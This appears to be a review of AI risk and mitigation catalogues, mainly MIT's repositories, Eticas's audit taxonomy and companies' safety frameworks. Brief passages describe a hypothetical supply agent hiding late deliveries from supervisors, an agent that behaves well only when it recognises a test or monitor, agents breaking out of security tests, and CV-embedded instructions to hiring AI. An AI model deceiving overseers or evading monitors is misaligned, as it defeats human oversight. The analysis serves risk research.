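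At least five more of the Repository's 24 subdomains have the same difficulty: inequality and worse jobs, the devaluation of human effort, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and pollution of the information ecosystem. Even an ideal set of model tests would therefore leave at least a quarter of the subdomains largely untested. To assess these risks, governments and researchers would have to collect data on companies, workers and institutions.

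## What measures have been proposed against the catalogued risks?

Proposed measures range from filtering training data to letting a company's board veto a release. The largest collection, the AI Risk Mitigation Repository, holds 2,206. Its users can look up who should take a measure, when, and against which risk, but not whether anyone has adopted it or whether it works.

### The 2025 evidence scan

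The Mitigation Repository grew out of a smaller project. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Alexander Saeri's team at MIT and the University of Queensland collected safeguards from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. These included NIST's profile for generative AI, a draft of the EU's code of practice, a British government paper on the most advanced AI systems, and a Californian bill that never became law. The team picked documents it considered foundational and widely discussed, and followed up their references, but did not search systematically. It copied out every mitigation, producing 831 entries.

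Slattery and colleagues built the Domain Taxonomy by revising an existing one. Saeri's team instead grouped the entries from four documents, tried several arrangements, and revised the result three times. The final taxonomy has four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Entries | Largest subcategory | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing (127) | Staged release, monitoring after release |
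| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management (125) | Board committees, whistleblower protection |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure (44) | Incident reporting, access for outside researchers |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Model safety engineering (38) | Protection against theft, content filters |

The other 16 entries do not fit any category. Some of them, such as "safety culture", describe a condition of an organisation rather than a single action that someone can carry out.

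As in the Risk Repository, documents split into more entries have more weight in the percentages. NIST's profile supplied 203 entries and the British paper 170, together 45% of the database, while the Californian bill supplied ten.

Model alignment has only nine entries, from five of the documents. The team highlighted this in the July 2025 version because it considers alignment fundamental to preventing catastrophes. However, the low count doesn't show that the subject is neglected, because the documents mostly advise organisations. Such a document might include "align the model with human intentions" as a single line, while thousands of researchers work on how to do it.

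### "Red teaming" and "risk management"

Lists of safeguards, like lists of risks, have a jingle problem, in which one name covers different things. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Two companies can truthfully report red teaming when one asked its staff to spend an afternoon trying to provoke rude answers from a chatbot and the other paid biologists to spend a month trying to get instructions for a weapon out of it.

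Saeri's team reports that documents use "red teaming" to mean different actions and make different people responsible for it. The evidence for this is fairly thin, mostly a 2024 paper by Michael Feffer and colleagues, who found many methods, many kinds of threat and little agreement on who should do the work. The scan's taxonomy puts red teaming under testing and auditing, along with audits, benchmarks and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws).

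The case for "risk management" is much better documented. All 13 documents discuss it, and the team found these three actions under the heading:

- The EU's draft code asks developers to assess whether their own safety and security frameworks are adequate.
- Gipiškis and colleagues recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an engineering method for finding hazards.
- NIST recommends that organisations update the checks they make before buying generative AI.

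A software engineer, a safety analyst and a purchasing manager could each carry out one of these measures without speaking to the others. Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on 50 safety practices in 2023, and "enterprise risk management" had the highest share of "I don't know" answers, at 26%. Saeri's team warns that an organisation could claim to be managing risk by doing almost anything that identifies or reduces a risk.

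The team admits that its own taxonomy has the same fault. Its definition of risk management overlaps with the subcategories for disclosure, monitoring and safety decisions. The team also found the two largest subcategories, testing and risk management, the hardest to define, so their vagueness probably explains part of their size.

### How the Mitigation Repository differs

The full review, published by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in 2026, used a systematic search and a written protocol instead of the hand-picked documents. The team searched Scopus, Crossref and a preprint server and screened over 12,000 records. It also consulted 104 experts on AI risk, who nominated another 90 documents.

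| | 2025 scan | Mitigation Repository |
|---|---|---|
| Documents included | 13 | 47 |
| Publication dates | 2023 to 2025 | 2018 to 2026 |
| Measures | 831 | 2,206 |
| Main classification | Four categories | Domain and instrument |
| Labels for actor, stage, risk and function | No | Yes |

The new taxonomy classifies each measure by its *domain*, which is what it aims to achieve, and its *instrument*, which is how it brings about change. For example, to stop thieves from copying a powerful model, the developer could encrypt it, a government could pass a security law, or an insurer could refuse to cover companies with poor security. These measures share an aim but work in different ways, and an official looking for something a government can do needs to be able to tell them apart.

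Each measure also has four other labels: the actor who carries it out, the stage of the AI system's life, the risk it addresses, and its function in managing risk (for example, identifying a risk or reducing it). The team considered all four for organising the 2025 taxonomy, but settled on a single arrangement that mixed life stage with whether a measure targets technology or people. With separate labels, users can choose the arrangement that suits them.

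The team revised the categories after feedback from 45 experts. It then classified the measures with help from a language model, and human reviewers checked every category the model suggested. That review made language models more useful for this task than for extracting measures from documents. When the team tried extraction in 2025, the models missed some measures, merged others and invented a few.

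Labels for rare kinds of measure are hard to check, as they were in the audit of benchmarks against the EU's code. If a category contains 2% of the entries, a random sample of 200 would include only about four from it.

The label for the risk addressed is also weak because documents don't always say which risk a measure addresses. Of the 13 documents in the 2025 scan, seven linked measures to risks explicitly, two only implied a link, and four did neither. If a document recommends "independent audits" without naming a risk, the coder, whether a person or a model, has to leave the label blank or use their own judgement. The Risk Repository's coders, by contrast, tried to follow the source's own wording.

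### What the proposals concentrate on

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, 55% of the measures act on AI systems. Developers are responsible for about 41% of the measures and deployers (the organisations that put AI systems to use) for 33%. The largest category is organisational accountability, with 13.4% of the measures (about 296 entries). Oversight of autonomous agents, societal resilience (society's ability to cope with harm from AI) and stewardship of computing resources each make up less than 2%.

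The emphasis on developers fits the Delphi experts' view of who is responsible, but they also put governance bodies near the top. If each measure has only one responsible actor, the remaining quarter or so are left to governments, users and everyone else.

The figure for agents may partly reflect which documents were reviewed, though it looks alarming after a summer in which AI agents broke out of security tests. About half of the 47 documents date from 2025. The selection criteria also excluded documents about a single type of AI system, so a detailed guide to overseeing agents would not have qualified. The measures may well exist in specialist papers, as with the literature on AI-assisted bioweapons that the Risk Repository leaves out. A bank about to deploy agents should look there as well.

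Societal resilience is more likely to be a real gap. Preparing hospitals for an engineered pandemic, or helping people to recognise cloned voices, isn't specific to any type of AI or any sector, so a general list could easily include it. Many lists probably don't because they address AI companies rather than hospitals. The 2025 documents mostly concerned organisations that develop or deploy the most capable systems, and Saeri's team noted at the time that regulators, buyers and affected communities got less attention.

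A small share of proposals does not prove that more are needed, because one effective way to shut down a misbehaving agent would be more useful than many policies on who should chair a committee.

### Working through one risk

A company building an AI agent that orders factory supplies might worry about the subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals", because an agent told to keep costs down might hide late deliveries from its supervisors.

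The Unified Control Framework, a set of 42 controls that Ian Eisenberg and colleagues published in 2025, has the clearest safeguard against this risk, CONTROL-037, "implement AI alignment validation system". A developer would have to do most of this work, since a customer who buys a finished agent can test how it behaves but usually can't retrain it. The work would naturally happen before release and again after every major update.

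The 2025 scan contains other measures that might help. The first two rows of this table are specific entries, and the rest are subcategories. The actors and stages are judgements based on the scan's definitions, not labels from the Mitigation Repository.

| Measure | Does the source link it to this risk? | Likely actor | Likely stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment validation system | Yes | Developer | Before release |
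| Evaluation for dangerous capabilities | Only to a neighbouring risk | Developer or outside tester | Before release |
| Staged deployment | Not specifically | Developer | During release |
| Monitoring after deployment | Not specifically | Developer and deployer | In use |
| Incident response | Not specifically | Developer and deployer | After something goes wrong |

The company has options besides testing before release. Some of the work falls to the factories, so the contract should say who watches the agent's orders. A factory buying the agent should ask the developer for the alignment test results.

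But the company still doesn't know how to build an "alignment validation system", what score the agent should need to pass, or what the tests would cost. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* raises the broader question of whether the concepts in risk frameworks can be traced to measurements that somebody has carried out. It describes the Risk Repository as "a map of the territory", which seems right for the Mitigation Repository too.

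The company also can't tell how much protection several measures give together. Suppose the agent would deceive its supervisors 100 times a year without safeguards, testing prevents half of those cases, and monitoring would catch half of any random set. If the two fail independently, 25 cases remain. If monitoring misses exactly the cases that testing missed, it adds nothing and 50 remain. This is a serious possibility because an agent that behaves well when it recognises a test may also behave well when it recognises a monitor. Saeri's team acknowledges that its taxonomy doesn't cover effectiveness, cost or interactions between measures.

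### Other ways of pairing risks with safeguards

Gipiškis and colleagues pair their measures with the sources of risk. This has an advantage over pairing them with harms, since one harm can have several sources. A lender's model might discriminate because its training data left out most women, or because staff used a model meant for mortgages to judge credit cards. Better data would fix only the first problem. A user who starts from "unfair discrimination" gets both remedies and has to work out which applies. Starting from the source avoids this, provided that the user already knows the cause. Their 83 measures concern general-purpose AI, so some would be irrelevant to a company with a simple scoring model.

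IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus is software that links the risks in IBM's AI Risk Atlas and other taxonomies to resources such as benchmarks and mitigations. Once a company has recorded a risk, a program can retrieve the linked tests and safeguards, so nobody has to search several spreadsheets. This saves time, but it doesn't improve a poor match between a risk and a safeguard.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, goes into much more depth on a narrower subject, the use of AI by terrorists or criminals for weapons and cyberattacks. It covers five kinds of safeguard:

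- filtering dangerous material out of the data before training
- further training that changes how the finished model responds
- monitoring how people use the model
- controlling who gets access to it
- evaluating it before deployment

For each measure, the review describes how developers have implemented it, what empirical evidence exists and where it falls short. A developer worried about bioweapons would learn more from this than from filtering 2,206 entries. However, most of the Risk Repository's 24 subdomains have no such review, and a developer may need the broad list first to know which reviews to look for.

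These resources aren't independent. Eisenberg's framework was one of the 13 documents in the 2025 scan. He is head of AI at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. In a testimonial for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, he says the resulting taxonomy informed how Credo AI organised its control mappings. If MIT's and Credo AI's resources now pair the same risks and safeguards, this is weak evidence that the pairing is right.

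### From proposals to evidence

The MIT AI Risk Initiative states that the Mitigation Repository shows which measures the literature proposes, not which ones organisations use or how well they work. The Delphi study doesn't fill this gap, because it defined its "pragmatic mitigations" so loosely that the expected reduction in risk can't be traced to specific entries in the repository.

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) criticises the 2025 taxonomy for drawing only on published literature, and adds categories based on what organisations did after real incidents. This is an improvement on proposals because these measures have been used, but it can't show that they would have prevented the incidents. Organisations that have just had bad publicity may also choose whatever looks decisive. For example, withdrawing a chatbot that gave a customer false advice stops the false advice, but also removes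 everything useful the chatbot did.

The existing databases would be more informative if they recorded how far each measure has been developed. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of research on children and teenagers, sorts countermeasures into the 23 subcategories from 2025 and labels each one "proposed", "designed or implemented" or "evaluated". A reader can then tell a parental control that somebody suggested from one that somebody tested with families. One person did the coding and checked it, and a measure labelled "evaluated" may not have worked. Adding such a field to the Mitigation Repository would let users filter out untried measures, but someone would have to look for studies of all 2,206 measures.

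Company reports could provide information about which mitigations are in use. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026) examined the public documents of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 71 reported at least one mitigation, but they rarely tied it to a specific risk. An investor who reads that a bank has "an AI ethics committee" cannot judge whether the committee reduces fraud, discrimination or anything else.

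The main international reporting scheme, the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process framework, doesn't ask companies to link their risks to mitigations. In its first round, 24 organisations submitted reports, and reviewers found the reports vague and hard to compare. Version 2.0, from May 2026, has more structured questions and separate ones for developers and deployers. According to Saeri and colleagues, a company could still complete it without naming any of its risks or saying how it mitigates them.

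### What PRIMER could add

Descriptions of AI risk mitigations are inconsistent, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative has proposed PRIMER, a standard for reporting them. The Initiative recommends it to developers and deployers for communicating what they do and to policymakers for planning.

Consistent descriptions would help readers distinguish between measures that share a name. If a company reported only that it "conducted red teaming", a reader couldn't tell whether testers had spent an afternoon asking the model rude questions or a month testing it for biological risks. The difference would be clear if the company also reported who did the testing, on which version of the model and against which risk. If many companies published such reports, researchers could also count how often companies use each kind of measure, which nobody can do reliably from annual reports.

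ISO/IEC 42001 sets a precedent for demanding this much detail. It requires organisations to list every control in a statement, with a written reason for including or excluding it. The exclusions are the valuable part, because companies rarely volunteer what they decided not to do. Unless a regulator or large customers insist on it, a voluntary standard such as PRIMER will attract reports mainly from companies that are proud of their safeguards.

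Evidence that these measures work is harder to get. The Mitigation Repository's review followed PRISMA, a checklist of what to report in a systematic review. PRISMA makes it easier to see how a review was done, but it can't improve the included studies. Similarly, a company's full description of a safeguard doesn't show that the safeguard works.

To find out whether a safeguard works, somebody has to compare outcomes with and without it. A bank could add a warning about cloned voices to a random half of its large phone transfers and count the frauds in each half. If 40 customers in 100,000 lost money without the warning and 25 in 100,000 lost money with it, the bank would have good reason to keep the warning. If the bank reported the result in a standard form, other banks could pool their results with it, which would be a benefit of PRIMER.

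Randomised trials suit frequent harms, but a developer can't test protection against a pandemic by randomising who gets it and waiting for an outbreak. For the rarest and worst risks, the evidence has to come from tests of the individual steps that lead to harm, such as how often a safeguard stops a skilled person from getting dangerous instructions, and from models of how those steps combine.

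## Do these syntheses improve how AI risks are managed?

There is much more evidence that people use the syntheses than that any of them has changed a decision or prevented a harm. Use in research is the best documented. Some companies have also built on the Repository, but the evidence that regulators use it comes mostly from its makers.

### What the makers promise

A team building software that ranks job applicants could go through the Repository's 24 subdomains at a design review and ask whether each one applies. They would probably have thought of discrimination already, but perhaps not of applicants hiding instructions to the AI in their CVs, which belongs under attacks on AI systems. An auditor could divide the work by the same subdomains, and a regulator could put the same questions to every company that sells such software. A researcher could look for subdomains that few frameworks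 mention.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its work as a shared reference for policymakers, a common foundation for companies' risk assessments and controls, and a way for researchers and auditors to develop evaluations and find neglected risks. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* adds that regulators could use its taxonomy of safeguards to turn a general duty, such as "implement appropriate risk controls", into more precise and measurable criteria.

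A regulator can use a taxonomy to check that a rule covers testing as well as staff training, but not to decide how much testing is enough. A company needs to know that in order to comply.

### Who uses the Repository, and for what

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 360 citations of its work, including in the 2025 and 2026 International AI Safety Reports, and more than 50 presentations, including talks at NIST and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A citation may be only a passing mention, and a talk at NIST doesn't mean NIST used anything from the Repository in a standard. The website has had over 800,000 views from over 370,000 users, about two per user. Most visitors probably only glanced at it, though people who download the database can use it without returning to the site.

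Better evidence would be a product, test or rule that somebody built differently because of the Repository. Credo AI's product comes closest. In his testimonial for the Initiative, Ian Eisenberg says the company's Harmonized Controls Framework connects over 100 regulations, over 80 risk scenarios and over 100 controls. He also says the Repository gave the company "a structured starting point" for its own risk taxonomy. He is in a position to know, but he says the framework's foundations "include" the Repository and its Mitigation Taxonomy, while the Initiative's summary makes the slightly stronger claim that Credo AI built the framework on them.

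If all 80 or so scenarios came from the 1,600 risks then in the database, Credo AI's staff must have merged or dropped most of the entries. How well the company's customers manage risk depends a good deal on those choices, which weren't part of the Repository.

Syntheses can also influence decisions through software. IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus includes content from the Repository alongside IBM's own atlas and NIST's framework, and can suggest relevant risks for an intended use. *GAF-Guard* (2025) presents AI agents that use this library to govern language models. Developers could therefore see risks from the Repository even if they have never heard of it, but it's unclear how often this happens because the library includes several taxonomies.

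Researchers leave clearer evidence of use, because their published studies show which categories they applied. *RiskNet*, from China, and *ASTRA*, from India, both draw on the causal labels, though *ASTRA* changes them considerably. Several other examples, including the incident tracker, the expert survey and the map of governance documents, come from the Repository's own team and its partners.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used the Repository to examine OpenAI's safety policy in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. Saeri directs the MIT project, so this isn't independent use either. The policy, published in April 2025, sets out how OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities and prioritises evaluating three: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Coggins and colleagues matched these priorities to parts of three subdomains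 and found that OpenAI did not prioritise evaluation in the other 21.

The figure of 21 out of 24 could easily mislead. OpenAI's policy is one of several parts of its safety work and concerns only "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Toxic content would hardly ever reach that threshold, so its absence from the policy doesn't show that OpenAI ignores it. The policy also didn't call for evaluations of whether models could help develop lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives. This omission is more telling, since these weapons could cause harm on that scale. Coggins and colleagues found it by looking inside a subdomain that OpenAI partly covers, and counting subdomains wouldn't have revealed it.

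The Initiative says that governments use its work to inform risk assessments, but it doesn't name a rule, standard or enforcement decision that resulted. Its five selected examples of use are a controls framework, open-source software, a comparison of safety frameworks, a governance toolkit and an incident tracker. Madhu Srikumar of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, says in a testimonial that the Repository helps the policy community have "more grounded discussions". This influence may be real but unrecorded, because officials rarely mention the lists they read before drafting a question.

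### From a named risk to a measurement

In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, the audit company Eticas argues that almost all risk taxonomies stop at the catalogue. An auditor who reads that a chatbot might leak personal data still has to decide what to test, how to score the result and what score is acceptable. Eticas compares the main frameworks on this point:

| Framework | Strength, according to Eticas | Weakness, according to Eticas |
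|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | The most comprehensive collection | Too many entries for planning an audit, with causes and harms side by side |
| AIR 2024 | Traceable to laws and company policies, and has its own benchmark | 314 types are laborious to apply, and the benchmark tests models, not systems in use |
| IBM's AI Risk Atlas | Comes with software and covers AI agents | Neglects controls that need human judgement |
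| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Guides the process of managing risk | Doesn't specify which risks to manage |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations can get certified | Checks an organisation's procedures, not what a model does |
| EU AI Act | Imposes binding duties | Asks for "appropriate" accuracy without a method for assessing it |

Eticas sells audits, and it compares the frameworks on something it offers itself, a way to measure risks, which most of them never tried to provide. It acknowledges that the Repository doesn't aim to show how to measure any risk. The criticism is still useful to a buyer who might mistake a long list of risks for a way to measure them.

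Eticas's alternative has 10 categories, 21 groups and 70 subcategories. It aims to let an auditor assess each subcategory with a single test procedure. It also separates a risk from its *mechanisms*, the ways the risk can appear. For example, a model can leak personal data because it has memorised its training data or because it reveals to one person what another has told it, and these mechanisms need different tests.

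Eticas gives a full worked example of the second mechanism, using results for a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark. The metric is how often the model reveals an email address it should have kept private.

| Test | Addresses revealed | Severity (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No example of the model revealing data | 0% | 1 |
| One example in the prompt | 51% | 4 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 84% | 5 |

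Eticas grades the subcategory by the worst severity found, here 5, which gives an E on a scale from A to E. It also marks the failure as "systemic" because two of the three tests scored at least 3. An average of 45% would have hidden the most useful finding, that the model protects data until someone shows it an example of data not being protected.

The severity thresholds depend on how the data is exposed. Memorised training data reaches severity 5 when a tester can extract it 30% of the time, while data from a conversation reaches it at 60%. Eticas explains that people who type in their own details have some idea that they are exposing them, but people whose details were in the training data don't.

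Eticas's method goes further than the Repository because it gives a buyer a result and shows which mechanisms nobody has tested. But its example shows only that the calculation can be done. Eticas says it has assessed over fifty AI systems, but the example uses published benchmark figures. Eticas describes the example's thresholds as a first attempt and keeps most of its other thresholds private. The example does not show that systems graded E later cause more harm than systems graded B.

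Because the grade is the worst result, it also depends on how harsh the auditor's tests are. An auditor who ran only the first test would have recorded severity 1 for the same model, and adding harsher tests can only worsen a grade. Two audit firms' grades are therefore comparable only if both use the same tests and thresholds. Eticas claims that audits based on its taxonomy remain comparable "at the conceptual level" even if the tests differ, but this amounts to little more than both firms having tested for leaks.

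Requiring one test per subcategory favours risks that can be tested. Eticas says that a system audit cannot measure copyright and patent questions, and none of its ten categories covers job losses or concentration of power. The broader catalogue is still useful as a reminder of these risks.

### One more taxonomy

Eticas begins by saying that at least 74 AI risk taxonomies now exist, and it then adds its own. Any synthesis could add to the number of taxonomies, because combining old categories usually means making new ones.

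The count of 74 is a poor test of this because it includes every framework in the Repository, whatever its date. Only 32 of them date from 2024 or later, and some of those appeared before the Repository's first release. The drop in new frameworks after 2024 may only reflect the end of the systematic search, so it doesn't show that the Repository discouraged new ones.

The count also misses reuse, because Slattery and colleagues exclude documents that only repeat someone else's classification. If 50 companies adopted the Repository's domains unchanged, none would be counted, while one company that invented its own would be. The figures can therefore show that people still create taxonomies, but not whether more people now reuse existing ones.

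Syntheses of AI risk frameworks have themselves increased the number of taxonomies. The MIT group has published the Causal Taxonomy, the Domain Taxonomy, the 2025 mitigation taxonomy and a different one for the Mitigation Repository. *When AI Fails, What Works?* then added four categories and nine subcategories to the 2025 mitigation taxonomy, which now has two versions, one with 23 subcategories and one with 32.

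Eticas defends this variety, arguing that research needs a comprehensive catalogue, development needs one that follows the stages of building a system, and audits need one that matches the tests. If so, the number of taxonomies matters less than how easily people can translate between them. Linking 74 frameworks through a common reference would take 74 mappings, compared with 2,701 (74 × 73 / 2) to connect every pair directly.

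The Repository could be that reference, and this may be the best argument for it. But each mapping loses some meaning, and two approximate matches in a row can link risks that have little in common. For example, "manipulation" might mean deepfake scams in one framework and flattering chatbots in another, and both could be mapped to the same subdomain.

### How faithfully people reuse it

A common reference also works only if people copy it correctly. In November 2024, Columbia University and the non-profit Mozilla brought together over 45 specialists in San Francisco to discuss openness and AI safety. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, reported the results and described the Repository in an appendix. They listed seven domains, but under different names:

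| The Repository's domain | Closest name in the Columbia report |
|---|---|
| Discrimination & toxicity | Fairness and bias |
| Privacy & security | Privacy |
| Misinformation | Misinformation and disinformation |
| Malicious actors & misuse | None |
| Human-computer interaction | Human autonomy and control |
| Socioeconomic & environmental harms | Economic impact; societal well-being |
| AI system safety, failures & limitations | AI system safety and security |

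Some of these are harmless paraphrases, but the missing domain matters because it covers fraud, cyberattacks and weapons. A company using the Columbia list as a checklist would have no heading for these risks. The list still has seven names because it splits one domain into two, so counting them would not reveal the omission.

The error seems to come from hasty summarising, since the same appendix credits McLean's review of AGI risks to two other researchers. The error probably did no harm at the meeting, because François and colleagues chose the risks they would address, such as child safety and privacy, from other taxonomies. The Repository therefore did not shape the report's scope, although the report cites it.

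Eticas's mappings have problems too. Eticas calls its subcategory for leaks of personal data an exact match for the Repository's privacy subdomain, but that subdomain also includes AI systems that correctly infer sensitive information. Its summary table shows no match between the Repository and its category for AI agents. That category includes failures among several agents, and the Repository has had a subdomain for multi-agent risks since 2025, so someone relying on the table would wrongly conclude that the Repository doesn't cover them.

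Coggins and colleagues, by contrast, reproduced all 24 subdomains. They had the advantage of a co-author who helped to write them.

### Do developers' safety frameworks draw on such lists?

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024, setting out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these against 65 criteria from other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover what the companies promise, not what they do, and they predate Anthropic's revision of its policy in February 2026.

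One criterion is that "risks from literature and taxonomies are well covered". It names the Repository's 2024 paper as an example, along with Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy and Hendrycks's list of catastrophic risks. For companies that make chatbots, it asks for four risks:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- manipulation
- loss of control through AI that does AI research autonomously

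Companies get further credit for citing the taxonomies or literature behind their choice. They can leave out most of the Repository's subdomains and still do well, which is reasonable because the documents are about catastrophes.

Stelling and colleagues report 63% for OpenAI and 43% for Google DeepMind as the highest scores on this criterion. The scale allows only 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%, so these figures are probably averages with the next criterion, on justifying any omissions. Both companies may have scored 75% for coverage, since averaging that with 50% for justification would give OpenAI 62.5%, and averaging it with 10% would give Google DeepMind 42.5%. The 10% would be odd, because the second criterion as written also accepts companies that cover all four risks and break down loss of control into parts, and Stelling and colleagues say that Google DeepMind does both.

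Even a clear score couldn't show that these companies had consulted a taxonomy, because a developer can identify cyberattacks and bioweapons as risks without one. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four areas of risk, and most don't explain why they chose those. The companies seem to learn more from one another than from taxonomies. According to Coggins and colleagues, Meta's criteria for choosing which risks to track reportedly informed OpenAI's, and OpenAI cites documents by Meta and Anthropic in support of some of its principles.

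Giving credit for citations could change this, but a footnote could be enough to earn it. California's SB-53 may even give companies a reason to keep their lists of risks short. It requires large developers to publish such frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating their own, so every risk a company adds brings commitments it could break.

### How a checklist can do harm

Spending two minutes on each of the Repository's 1,725 entries would take over 57 hours, so a team reviewing one product will use the 24 subdomains instead. These are broad enough to tick off easily. The team with the job-application software could delete applicants' names and tick "privacy", even though the software still infers from gaps in a CV that an applicant has been ill. A list without likelihood or severity also doesn't show which risks need more time.

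Eticas's method reduces the temptation to tick boxes, because an auditor has to report a result for each mechanism. But grading can also become box-ticking if a company that wants a better grade trains its model to pass the known tests, which may not make it safer.

The greater worry is that people will stop looking for risks that aren't on the list. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on committing to search for unknown risks before releasing a model. An earlier version of OpenAI's policy acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk, but the later version omits that promise. Meta scored 63% on watching for new risks after release, when people are already using the model.

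These companies work from short lists of their own and still neglect unknown risks, so their neglect is not evidence that syntheses make people complacent. The Repository might help, because someone who reads about 24 kinds of risk may find a 25th easier to imagine. But people might also assume that a list of 1,725 risks is complete, which they would not assume of a list of four.

As a simple precaution, a team could write down its own concerns before opening the list, so that the list can only add to them. At the end, the team could also ask what the list has missed.

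### What would show a benefit

The most practical study would randomise review teams. Each team would get the same description of an AI product, in which researchers had planted ten serious problems. Half the teams would review it in their usual way, and the other half would also get a list of the Repository's subdomains. Independent judges who didn't know which teams had the list would count the problems found, the false alarms and the changes each team made to the design. Some of the ten problems should be missing from the Repository, to test whether the list makes people miss them.

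A study of whether a list of risks helps teams find more problems would be affordable. Suppose that teams usually find about five problems, with a standard deviation of two, and that the list helps them find one more. The study would need about 63 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. It would not show whether the problems get fixed, and persuading a company to fix a problem is harder than finding it on paper.

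Measuring harm directly would take a much larger study. If 2% of products caused a serious incident each year, and using the Repository halved that to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 products in each group to detect the difference. They also couldn't just compare companies that use the Repository with those that don't, because companies that look for such a list are probably more careful already.

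The MIT AI Risk Initiative has published testimonials, examples and audience figures, and Eticas's validation shows that its grading procedure runs from start to finish. Neither compares results with and without a synthesis. Stelling and colleagues say their scores are relevant to safety only under the assumption that better frameworks go with lower risk. A member of the Initiative is leading a study of how people interact with AI incident databases, which could show whether users change anything as a result, but not whether the changes help.
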